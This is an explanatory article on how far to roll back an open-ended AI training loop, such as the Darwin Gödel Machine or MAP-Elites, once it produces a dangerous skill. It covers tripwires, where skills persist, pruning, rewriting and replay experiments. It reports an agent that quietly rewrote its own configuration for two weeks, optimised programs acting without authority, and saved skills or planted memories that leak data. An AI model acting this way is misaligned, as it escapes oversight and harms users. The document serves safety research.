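# How far to roll back an open-ended AI training loop that has produced a dangerous skill

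## What an open-ended loop stores, and what happens when it crosses a hazard threshold

An open-ended loop is an automated search with no fixed end goal. It takes something it has already produced, such as an AI agent, a program or a practice task, makes an altered copy, tests it, and keeps some of the results as starting points for later rounds. The idea comes from biological evolution, and for decades it was used mostly in artificial life, a field that studies evolving populations of simple programs. Newer loops use large language models to write the alterations and have produced working software agents. The stored results are called the archive, and each one is an entry.

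Because nobody specifies the end product, such a loop can produce a skill its operators never asked for, like breaking into computer networks. After stopping the loop, the operators must decide how much of the accumulated material to delete. They can delete the dangerous entry alone, delete it and everything that descends from it, restore the part of the loop that invents tasks to an earlier state, or restart the loop from scratch. The loop may rebuild the skill from what is left (rediscovery) if they remove too little, but removing too much may lose weeks of search.

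### The loop in five steps

Most open-ended loops choose a parent from the archive, vary it, produce or choose a task, test the new version on that task, and decide whether to store it. A well-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is a Python program wrapped around a commercial language model. The agents change the program's tools, prompts and working procedure, while the model stays frozen. The archive begins with a single agent that can run shell commands and edit files.

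To choose a parent, the DGM gives every agent a weight. For an agent that solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its benchmark tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents that the loop has not yet tried much. An agent at 50% with nine children weighs 0.050, and an untried agent at 20% weighs 0.047, so the two stand almost the same chance. No agent short of a perfect score ever drops to zero.

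The loop uses two models to create each variation. OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, and the result is the child.

The DGM's tasks come from two fixed benchmarks, SWE-bench (repairs to real software repositories) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). It therefore has no environment generator, the part of a loop that produces new tasks or worlds. Other loops do have one, such as POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that have to cross them.

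Testing runs in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, each child first gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 only if it scores above 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children kept that editing ability. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot set, the best agent solved 30.7% and the first solved 14.2%.

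### What the archive keeps, and why it keeps weak entries

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, follows a stricter storage rule. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, meaning that it looks for many different good solutions at once. The designer picks a few features of behaviour, such as a walking robot's speed and step height, and divides each into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm tests each new candidate, finds the cell that matches its features, and stores it if the cell is empty or if the candidate outscores the current occupant, which it replaces. Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a clumsy robot stays in the grid until the algorithm finds a better one with a similar speed and step height.

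Novelty search, from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the score altogether. It treats each candidate's behaviour as a point, for example the spot where a robot ends up in a maze, and measures how far that point lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ in the current population and the archive:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,\mu_i)$$

In the usual version, a candidate enters the archive when $\rho$ exceeds a set value. The archive records where the search has already been, so deleting an entry makes the area around it count as new again.

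All of these rules are designed to let poor performers stay. A stepping stone is an entry that makes a later skill easier to reach, whether or not it is useful itself. The DGM offers some evidence that stepping stones matter. In the lineage of its best SWE-bench agent, two children, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and the loop built on them anyway. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues always chose the top scorer as parent, the loop reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, against 50.0% and 38.0% with the normal rule. Without an archive, with each agent building on the latest version, it reached 23.0% and 14.0%. Three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps there look larger than chance.

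This makes a skill harder to remove. If weak entries can lead to useful skills many rounds later, they can presumably lead to dangerous ones too, and a weak entry will pass any test for danger.

### Thresholds, tripwires and detection lag

A hazard threshold is a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which the operators have said they will stop and act. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal counterpart. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that a future product $A$ would do, and let $M_t$ be an observer's predictive model after seeing everything the loop has made up to time $t$. The estimated risk is then

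$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

and the product counts as acceptably safe if $R_t(A)\le\epsilon$. The weak point is $M_t$. On the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt, an open-ended system always goes on to make things that are harder to predict from today's knowledge than its present output. A finding of safety at time $t$ therefore doesn't cover what comes later, and testing has to continue while the loop runs.

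The tripwire is a test that runs during training and shows whether the loop has crossed the hazard threshold. Because it has to run so often, it will usually use fewer resources and be coarser than a full safety evaluation. The DGM's staged testing illustrates how a dangerous agent could be missed. If operators scheduled hazard tests the same way, they would test the two top scorers most thoroughly and everything else only briefly, but the dangerous agent might not score well on the benchmark.

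Detection lag is the time between a skill's first appearance and its discovery. A skill that appears at iteration 160 and is found by a tripwire at iteration 200 has had 40 iterations to spread. How far it spreads depends a lot on whether it helps the agents that have it to score. Suppose the loop makes one agent per iteration and stores half of them, roughly the DGM's rate, so that the archive holds 80 entries at iteration 160 and gains 20 more by iteration 200. If the loop picked parents purely at random, each of the 80 entries would gain an average of about 0.25 stored descendants in that time (20 × 1/80).

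The DGM's formula for choosing parents gives a weight of 0.5 to an agent that scores 50% and has no children, and about 0.06 to one that scores 30% and has one child. If a dangerous skill lifted the first agent to its higher score, that agent would be about eight times as likely as the second to become a parent, and children that inherited the skill would inherit the advantage. Descent was uneven in the DGM's SWE-bench run, where a burst of later agents all built on agent 24.

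In practice, lags can be long for more ordinary reasons. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that an agent running on OpenClaw, an autonomous-agent program, scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to the agent's configuration file. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed the drift. The report is an anecdote from a web post about agent permissions.

### Where the skill can persist

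Deleting the agent that tripped the test doesn't necessarily delete the skill. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey with a pool of 683 papers, sort the state that a self-modifying agent carries forward into model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflow rules. They also point out that the same content can be harmless as passing context and dangerous once it becomes part of a reusable skill. A loop with an archive adds further hiding places outside any single agent. A carrier is any place where the dangerous skill, or what the loop needs to rebuild it, can persist:

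- entries, meaning the flagged agent and any other agent that has the skill;
- relatives, since descendants inherit code from the flagged agent, while its parent and siblings may hold most of the ingredients;
- tasks, because a generator that has adapted to skilled agents may go on setting problems that reward the skill;
- the selection rule, together with the stored scores that it reads;
- the variation operator, which is whatever turns a parent into a child, and which produced the skill once already;
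- logs, which can hold a description of the skill or a transcript of its use.

In the DGM, logs influence the next edit because o1 reads the parent's log before it proposes a change. The variation operator matters most when the loop also trains its language model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that developers can easily revert a bad prompt, but that a fault trained into a model's parameters is very hard to trace.

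The role of stored scores is less obvious. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that check permissions before acting. Some of the optimised programs reused an earlier permission instead of checking again, which saved resources and passed every test. The experimenters then introduced a rule that let someone upstream revoke a permission without changing the local version number these programs relied on, and the programs acted without authority.

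In 22 of 48 runs using archive code from the DGM and a similar framework, OpenEvolve, selection by the old scores kept returning the same unsafe program up to iteration 100. Each of those archives also contained a correct program. In a matched comparison, the experimenters re-scored the stored programs under the new tests at iteration 20 and continued the search to iteration 60. The selected programs were then correct on the original test suite in all 48 runs, though 3 were still unsafe on independently composed tests. A dangerous skill differs from a faulty permission check, but outdated scores should likewise be able to keep steering the loop towards material that the operators now want to avoid.

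### The four rollbacks

An archive is contaminated if it holds the dangerous skill or material derived from it. The four ways of dealing with a contaminated archive differ in which carriers they affect.

| Rollback | What the operators do | What it clears | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune an entry | Delete the one entry that tripped the test | That entry | Relatives, other entries with the skill, tasks, selection rule and other entries' scores, variation operator, logs |
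| Roll back a lineage | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | The entry and all its recorded descendants | Ancestors and siblings, entries that took over the skill without a recorded link, tasks, selection rule, variation operator, and logs unless the operators delete them too |
| Rewind the environment generator | Return the task-making part to a state from before the skill appeared | Tasks and generator settings newer than that state | Every entry, including the dangerous one, plus the selection rule, variation operator and logs |
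| Restart the loop | Go back to the first agent and an otherwise empty archive | All later entries, generated tasks, stored scores, and logs if the operators wipe them | The variation operator, the selection rule as written, the starting tasks |

Rewinding only the generator leaves the dangerous agent in place, so operators would normally delete that agent too. Even a restart leaves the variation operator unchanged. If operators restarted the DGM, the same frozen language model would begin modifying the same first agent again.

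An option between the last two rows is to restart from a snapshot, a complete saved copy of the loop's state at one moment. If the operators had one from iteration 150, they could restart there instead of from zero. They would keep 150 iterations of work, including any stepping stones toward the skill that appeared at iteration 160.

Lineage rollback depends on a log of what each entry was built from, including what its author could see when writing it. A pointer to the parent is enough only if agents never see one another's work. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for self-extending agents that removes whole lineages. When it retires an agent that has children, it retires the entire subtree, deepest agent first. Retired agents can no longer run, but their memory stays until a separate collection step removes it. The runtime can also rewind an agent to an earlier turn and restore files from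 an undo journal, but it cannot take back a web request that has already gone out. Similarly, none of the four rollbacks can reach a copy that has left the system.

### What the safety literature says about recovery

Two position papers address the safety of open-ended AI, and both focus on preventing loss of control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended system sets only incentives and surroundings, much as an economic regulator does, whereas the designer of an ordinary learning system states the objective. Small changes at the start of an open-ended process can also have effects that nobody foresees. The paper's proposals include human intervention to stop a harmful agent and research on "selective discovery", which means filling the wanted cells of a MAP-Elites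 grid without ever finding a high-scoring solution for any cell on a list of unwanted ones. The paper makes few firm recommendations and does not discuss rollback.

To learn how predictable open-ended search is, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, forking it into independent copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. Forking an archive the same way just after deleting a skill from it would show how often the skill comes back.

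Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety together, and they call for continuous oversight and limits on how much each product may differ from the last. They mention rollback only once, in a table of mitigations that lists "rollback or retraining" as the response to failure in general AI safety and "early intervention and trajectory abortion" as the response for open-ended systems. They do not defend the contrast or explain what should happen to the archive after an abort.

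Their section on traceability suggests one possible reason. If small changes cascade through the process, operators may be unable to tell how a bad outcome arose, and so which earlier state was safe. The DGM's developers are more optimistic. They kept a complete record of code changes and evaluations, which they say makes rollback possible. They never needed to try it, because they found no harmful behaviour in their agents.

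No known published study compares the four rollbacks in one loop. The closest is the permission experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which looks at four responses to a failed program: keep it running, restore the original program, roll back to a stored program that passes the current tests, or pause. In the cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed (6 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5), restoring the original program always restored safety, while keeping the failed program never did. When a rule change invalidated every stored program, pausing prevented unsafe actions until the editor produced a version that passed.

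In the main study, rolling back to a program that passed the current tests led to fully correct final programs and kept over 43% of the savings in running costs, not counting the cost of the tests. Starting repairs from the original program instead of the failed one also improved recovery, by an amount that varied with the editing model.

These responses determine which program runs and which one the editor works on next, but they don't remove a lineage or rewind a task generator. The failure is also easier to fix, because a faulty permission check can be replaced with a correct one, whereas further search could find a dangerous skill again.

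*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, counts only 27 works out of 435 that expose any rollback mechanism. That figure combines mechanisms for restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair whatever was derived from a bad update, or on what happens once adaptation resumes.

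Ren and colleagues trace the idea to the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid an agent's self-modifications by backtracking to enforce long-term gains in reward. That algorithm would have kept a dangerous skill that earned high reward. Evidence on the separate options has to come from related systems instead: libraries of agent skills, agent memory, digital evolution, microbes, and attempts to make trained models unlearn.

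## Pruning single entries

Pruning only the entry that tripped the hazard test loses the least of the four rollbacks, because the operators keep every other result of the search. But under the storage rules of both MAP-Elites and novelty search, deleting an entry makes it easier for a similar one to enter the archive once the loop resumes.

### Identify, remove, resume

The operators first have to identify the entry. That is simple when the tripwire tests agents one at a time. In a skill library, an agent may load several saved skills for one task, and a harmful result doesn't show which of them caused it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, tackle a related problem, which is finding the skills that make a coding agent worse at its job. Their system logs every task on which the agent used a skill $s$ and computes

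$$\hat c(s)=\frac{\text{successes}(s)-\text{failures}(s)}{\text{trials}(s)}$$

The system retires a skill after at least 100 logged trials if its score is −0.10 or lower. With this rule, a cap of 50 active skills and a style guide for new ones, the pass rate on held-out programming tasks rose by 32.8 percentage points over 100 rounds. A harsher variant retired any skill with a score of zero or below after only 20 trials. The library shrank to two active skills, and the pass rate ended 1.9 points below where it began. Over 20 trials, luck can move the score by about 0.44, so the variant retired useful skills along with bad ones.

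Operators can act on fewer than 100 harmful trials if they quarantine the suspect entry instead of deleting it, because they can restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. The loop can't choose a quarantined entry as a parent or load it as a skill. The entry is still a working copy of the skill, so operators have to store it where the agents can't read it.

Some algorithms, including novelty search, keep a working population separate from the archive. The operators have to remove the agent from both before they resume, or it will keep producing offspring.

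### What an emptied cell lets in

In a MAP-Elites grid, a candidate with features $b$ and score $p$ enters the archive if

$$P(b)=\varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad P(b)<p$$

where $P(b)$ is the score of the agent already in that cell. Suppose a cell holds a dangerous agent that scores 0.9. A candidate that lands there with a score of 0.3 fails. Once the operators delete the dangerous agent, the cell is empty and the same candidate gets in, as would one scoring 0.01. The next arrival then has to beat 0.3, where before the deletion it had to beat 0.9. Nothing in the rule concerns danger, so a clumsy version of the deleted skill that scores 0.31 now qualifies.

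The operators could raise the score needed to enter the cell by restoring the agent that the dangerous one had displaced. If that agent was harmless and scored 0.7, later candidates would have to beat 0.7. But standard MAP-Elites discards an agent when a better one takes its cell, so this works only if the operators have kept copies.

How soon the emptied cell refills depends on its neighbours. MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly from the filled cells. Suppose 99 filled cells remain after the deletion, and only the four adjacent to the gap can produce a child that lands in it, each in one attempt out of ten. The chance of refilling the cell is then 4/99 × 1/10, or about 0.4%, per round, and the average wait is about 250 rounds.

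The new occupant of an emptied cell will probably descend from an entry nearby on the map. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, traced the parents of stored entries in an experiment that evolved small neural networks. Most parents came from the same region of the map as their offspring, and none of those sampled came from more than halfway across it. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, expect the best solutions in different cells to cluster in one part of the space of possible genomes. The agents that refill an emptied cell may therefore share much of their code with the one the operators deleted.

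### Why novelty search rewards the deleted behaviour

The novelty score $\rho$ is a candidate's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A small example shows how a deletion changes it. Seven stored behaviours sit at integer positions 0 to 6 on a line, with the dangerous one at position 3. We set $k=2$ and admit a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds 0.8.

While that entry is in the archive, a copy of it has neighbours at distances 0 and 1, so the copy's novelty is 0.5 and it is not admitted. After the entry is deleted, the copy's nearest neighbours are at positions 2 and 4, both at distance 1, so its novelty rises to 1.0 and it is admitted. Every other candidate between positions 2.5 and 3.5 also scores 1.0, so close variants of the deleted behaviour are admitted too.

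In general, if the deleted entry was one of a candidate's $k$ nearest neighbours, at distance $d$, and the next neighbour out is at distance $d'$, the candidate's novelty rises by

$$\Delta\rho=\frac{d'-d}{k}$$

A larger $k$ makes the relative increase smaller. On a longer line with the same spacing and $k=10$, the copy's novelty rises 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0.

The loop will favour new ground over the gap as long as any remains. In the example with $k=2$, a candidate at position 7, just beyond the explored range, scores 1.5. But if 0 and 6 are the limits of what agents can do, the gap at position 3 has the highest novelty of any position.

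Mouret and Clune describe a broader form of this problem, which they call cycling. A population moves from one area to another and back again, with no record of where it has been. They say the archive in one version of novelty search limits cycling but doesn't eliminate it, while MAP-Elites avoids it because it has only an archive. That advantage depends on filled cells staying filled, and manually deleting an entry empties its cell.

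The closest experimental evidence comes from archives with a size limit. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) measured whether old behaviour became novel again. It calculated $Q(i,j)$, the average novelty of generation $i$'s population measured at a later generation $j$. If the search keeps track of the behaviours it has already visited, $Q(i,j)$ should fall below the population's original novelty, $Q(i,i)$, and stay low.

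The harder test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and recorded each path as 16 points (32 numbers). With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the novelty of old populations fell at first and then rose, in at least one case above its original value. Larger archives seemed to reduce the problem, though each size had only three runs. In a simpler maze, where only the robot's final position counted and the archive could hold 10,000 entries, the novelty of old populations stayed low. A size limit removes far more than one entry from an archive, so these results support the direction of the effect but give little indication of how strong it would be after a single deletion.

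Keeping every entry wouldn't stop the search from returning either. In a later note, *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022), the same three researchers ran novelty search along a spiral. With an unlimited archive, the population moved outwards, then back towards the centre, in swings that shrank over time. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries were too small to produce a full return, and reliable coverage of the spiral took more than 1,000. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues similarly propose that the search goes to unexplored areas first, then back to explored ones because their density is never quite even. An archived point therefore makes its surroundings less rewarding only for a while.

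### Keeping a record of the removed behaviour

Operators can avoid the extra reward by deleting the agent's code and keeping a description of its behaviour. This is easy in novelty search, because the novelty score uses only behaviour. If the point at position 3 stays in the archive, a copy still scores 0.5 and fails. In MAP-Elites, operators can leave the old score of 0.9 in the cell with no agent attached, so weak candidates still fail. The algorithm would have to skip that cell when it picks parents.

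A dangerous successor that scores 0.95 would still enter, so the operators need a rule that rejects every candidate in the region, whatever its score or novelty. A precedent from optimisation is tabu search, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes as avoiding areas it has already searched. The "selective discovery" that Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman proposed would also need a list of unwanted cells.

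The record of deleted entries has to feed into the rule that admits candidates, which an ordinary log doesn't do. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map what different computing substrates can do, keeps a database of its results alongside the archive. The search reads only the archive, so a behaviour deleted from the archive but kept in the database would still count as new.

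Recognising variants is the hardest part. In the line example, barring everything within 0.4 of position 3 lets through a variant at 3.5, while barring everything within 1.1 also excludes the harmless behaviours at 2 and 4. Straight-line distance can also mislead. On the spiral, two points on neighbouring arms can be close together but far apart along the curve, so barring a circle around one stretch would also exclude parts of the arms beside it.

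The measured features may also have little to do with danger. A walking robot's speed and step height do not indicate whether it can damage a door, and a harmless robot may well fall in the same cell as a harmful one. An agent written by a language model could carry out the same network intrusion with different code and tools. A useful record would have to describe the skill's effect, and checking a candidate against it would require a test much like the tripwire.

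Even when the recognition works, barring a region may block the route to harmless designs elsewhere. Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen entries and found that the lineages often passed through many regions of the map.

The description is also sensitive, because one detailed enough to catch variants reveals what the skill does and perhaps how. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model reads logs before proposing the next change, so listing forbidden skills in those logs could lead it to propose them. It would be safer to keep the description in a separate filter that checks finished candidates and returns only "accept" or "reject". Even then, the loop could learn roughly what the filter rejects after enough rejections.

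BR-NS, which Salehi and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps a less readable record of the behaviours a search has visited. It uses two neural networks, the first of which is random and never changes. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output for visited behaviours, so a large mismatch signals a new behaviour. Deleting an agent does not change the second network, so the agent's behaviour stays familiar. In the four-legged robot task, old behaviours registered as new again less often with BR-NS than with any of the three archives.

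The networks in BR-NS don't preserve distances between behaviours, so a close variant of a visited behaviour may still score as novel, and the novelty values fluctuate during training. BR-NS was meant to handle complex behaviour descriptions and save computing time. Its developers did not test it as a way to keep a search out of a region.

### Rewriting an entry instead of deleting it

Deletion and barring both discard whatever was useful in the entry. When a skill is a written procedure, operators can try to cut out the dangerous step and keep the rest. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that save procedures from past tasks and reuse them.

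In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works on a software repository. The hook sends local configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard hooks. The agent finds the saved skill and writes a hook that leaks the files again. The same request is safe without that skill.

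Their benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes, each with seven blocks of three tasks. Blocks 1, 3 and 5 contain malicious requests, and blocks 2, 4 and 6 contain related harmless work. The skill library is updated after each of these six blocks. The last block is a new session with three harmless tasks. Everything except the skill library is wiped between tasks, so new harm in the last block must come from a saved skill.

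The experimenters tried 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. In two combinations they examined more closely, the harm rate in the new session was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after the first malicious block and 41.3% after all three. Most of the increase came from the first three bad examples, so a tripwire would have little time to trigger.

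SafeEvolve, their countermeasure, acts when the agent writes a skill and again when it reuses one:

1. A language model called the critic reads each new skill and its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks the unsafe passages.
2. A second model, the deleter, may cut those passages or narrow a rule that is too general. It may not add text.
3. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original goes into the library with the critic's findings attached.
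4. When a later task calls for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness and risk. If the task ends in harm, every skill that the agent retrieved for it gets a mark, and a skill with enough marks is retired.

The ban on adding text is a sensible precaution because it stops the deleter from writing a new dangerous step. But with the ban in place, the deleter also can't replace the step it removes with a safe one.

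A variant called SafeEvolve-UP is meant to preserve more useful work. It accepts an edited skill only if it still performs well enough on a small set of harmless tasks. If the edit fails, the original goes into soft quarantine, a reversible hold that comes before retirement. Mao and colleagues compared both versions with other protections on the OpenClaw agent, averaging the results over two skill-writing methods.

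| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved in new session | Harm in new session | Harmless tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, usefulness signals only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based security tool | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Each row covers 150 task runs, so harmful runs fell from 32 (21.3%) to 6 (4.0%) with SafeEvolve. SecureClaw had 7, and its agents finished more of their work. SafeEvolve's advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills. This matters more in an open-ended loop than in ordinary use, because an unsafe entry that has done no harm can still become a parent of later entries.

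Rewriting seems to explain only part of the result. When the experimenters switched off the deleter, the number of runs with harm rose from 6 to 11, but the share of unsafe skills in the library barely changed (18.1%, compared with 18.8% with the deleter on). When they switched off safety-based retirement of skills, unsafe retrieval doubled to 17.3% and the completion rate rose to 60.7%. Removing whole skills therefore accounted for much of the drop in unsafe retrieval and much of the lost usefulness.

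SafeEvolve also filters skills while the loop runs, whereas operators with a contaminated archive need to clean up skills already stored. They could run the critic and deleter over every stored skill, but Mao and colleagues didn't test that. The method suits an otherwise useful procedure with one bad step. If the dangerous skill is breaking into networks, the whole entry may be the problem, and the cuts may leave nothing worth keeping.

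### Damage to harmless entries

Removal can also destroy things the operators wanted to keep. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents with long-term memory. During an ordinary task, each of its 310 cases plants a malicious instruction in the agent's memory, such as a standing rule to share details of a home's locks and cameras with an after-sales group. The agent then gets a request to repair its memory. The request is the same in every case and doesn't identify the bad instruction.

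A repair succeeds only if the malicious instruction is gone or harmless and every harmless memory on a list survives in substance. The experimenters ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, and counted only cases in which the malicious instruction had taken hold. On average, the agents removed the instruction in 86.3% of these cases and kept all the listed memories in 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

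The joint success rate can't be calculated from the first two figures alone, because multiplying them, which gives 53.9%, assumes that the two outcomes are independent. Subtracting the joint rate from each figure gives the share of cases in which only that outcome occurred.

| | All listed memories kept | At least one lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction removed | 56.1% | 30.2% | 86.3% |
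| Malicious instruction remains | 6.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

About a third of the successful removals (30.2 out of 86.3) also damaged something harmless. The results varied widely between set-ups. With the A-MEM memory system, the joint rate was 93.3% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 and 21.2% for another agent program, Hermes, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each set-up ran each case only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

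Operators who delete an archive entry by its identifier should do much better, because they don't need an agent to find it. The risk returns when they can describe the skill but can't list the entries that contain it, and have a language model search the archive and clean it up. Afterwards, they need to check a set of harmless entries as well as repeat the hazard test. The hazard test alone would have passed the 30.2% of cases in which the agent removed the malicious instruction but also lost harmless memories.

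## Rediscovery from surviving stepping stones

After operators prune a dangerous entry, the archive usually still holds the material the loop built it from. The skill is more likely to return, and to return sooner, if the surviving entries are close to it or if the variation operator can write much of it without them. The best measurements come from experiments with bacteria and evolving computer programs, where the chance of return ranged from too small to detect to nearly certain, depending on the point from which evolution resumed.

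### Measuring the chance of return

Let $S$ be the state of the loop after the deletion, meaning the surviving entries with their scores, the tasks, the selection rule and the variation operator. Let $T$ be the number of further iterations until a child first crosses the hazard threshold again. The chance of rediscovery within $t$ iterations is

$$q_t(S)=\Pr(T\le t\mid S)$$

Any such figure needs a time limit, because a loop with even a small, steady chance of producing the skill in each iteration will produce it eventually. If that chance has a constant value $h$, then

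$$q_t=1-(1-h)^t$$

At $h=0.1\%$, the skill has about a 10% chance of returning within 100 iterations and a 63% chance within 1,000. In practice $h$ changes, because the loop keeps adding entries, some of which may be closer to the skill.

Operators can't calculate $q_t$ for a real archive, but they can estimate it by forking the cleaned loop into many copies with different random seeds and counting those that bring the skill back. Biologists developed this method, called a replay experiment, to study how far evolution depends on its own history. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) give computer scientists a guide to it in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. They call the percentage of successful replays from a given point the population's potentiation at that point. If none of 100 replays succeeds, the true chance could still be as high as 3%.

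Comparing potentiation at several points shows when the skill became likely. Suppose a skill appeared at iteration 160, and the operators run 100 replays each from iterations 0, 40, 80 and 120. If the skill returns in 2, 3, 45 and 50 of them, respectively, the largest increase came between iterations 40 and 80. They then replay from iteration 60, see which half contains the increase, and keep halving. About six more starting points narrow it down to a single iteration, so the search takes roughly 1,000 replays, compared with 16,000 for replaying from all 160 iterations. The search can miss a brief rise in potentiation that soon reverses.

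Ferguson and Lalejini recommend ending each replay at the same total age as the original run, so a replay from generation 300 of a 1,000-generation run gets 700 generations. Later starting points then get less time, so a rise in potentiation can't result from a longer search. Operators who want $q_t$ for a fixed $t$ would instead give every replay the same number of iterations.

### A jump that the scores did not show

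To demonstrate the method, Ferguson and Lalejini evolved 1,000 populations of 500 small programs for 200 generations. The programs had to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Only three populations produced a perfect program, while 529 got stuck solving 75% of the training cases. Ferguson and Lalejini reran the three successful populations with the same random seeds, saved a complete snapshot at every generation, and started 100 replays from each snapshot up to the generation in which the solution appeared.

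Population A found the solution at generation 75. Its potentiation had jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, and by generation 57 practically every replay succeeded. Population B found its solution at generation 120, after potentiation jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93. In Population C there was almost no warning, because a single event around generation 170 both made the solution likely and produced it. Before that, the population had solved 99% of the training cases without becoming likely to solve the rest.

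If the perfect program had been a dangerous skill, the operators could have restored Population A to generation 60, before anyone had seen the skill, and it would almost certainly have returned. They would have had to go back to generation 38 or earlier. They could not have seen this from the scores, because the best score stayed at 75% throughout the jump, or from the successful program's ancestry, because the dominant lineage gained no mutation at that point. The change must have been elsewhere in the population or in its composition.

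Population B's dominant lineage gained two mutations at the jump. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest separating their effects by starting a separate batch of replays with each mutation alone. They call this an engineered replay, meaning one that starts from a state that never occurred in the original history. Deleting entries from an archive and resuming the loop is also an engineered replay. They advise running ordinary replays as a baseline, which for the operators would mean replays from an old snapshot. If the skill returns more often from the cleaned archive than from a snapshot taken at iteration 40, the cleaning has left behind something that the loop had not yet built at iteration 40.

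The main obstacle to replays is the resources they require. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, running 100 replays of 80 iterations each, one after another, would take nearly four years. Ferguson and Lalejini consider replays impractical for systems in which a single run is already expensive. Operators can save storage by keeping smaller samples instead of full snapshots, but sampling biases the results. A loop that calls a hosted language model also may not be repeatable from its random seed, so its operators have to save snapshots during the original run.

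### Many routes to the same function

The classic evidence on stepping stones comes from Avida, a platform where small self-copying programs mutate and compete for processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave these organisms extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, which requires at least five coordinated uses of the organisms' only logic instruction. The ancestor could copy itself but perform no logic functions, and 23 of the 50 populations descended from it evolved EQU.

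The first EQU organism differed from its parent by a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and by a double mutation in the other four. In one population traced in detail, the first EQU organism had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. Of those 35, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of those 27 had appeared in the lineage before EQU first worked. Pruning that organism and keeping its parent would have left the population one mutation away from the same function.

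Removing a particular stepping stone may do little if there are other routes. Lenski and colleagues tested something close to this by withdrawing the reward for one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each of the 36 possible choices. EQU evolved at least once under every choice, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). It evolved in 46% of populations when every function earned a reward, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. In the original experiment, the parents of the first EQU organisms each performed between four and eight simpler functions, and no simpler function was performed by all of them.

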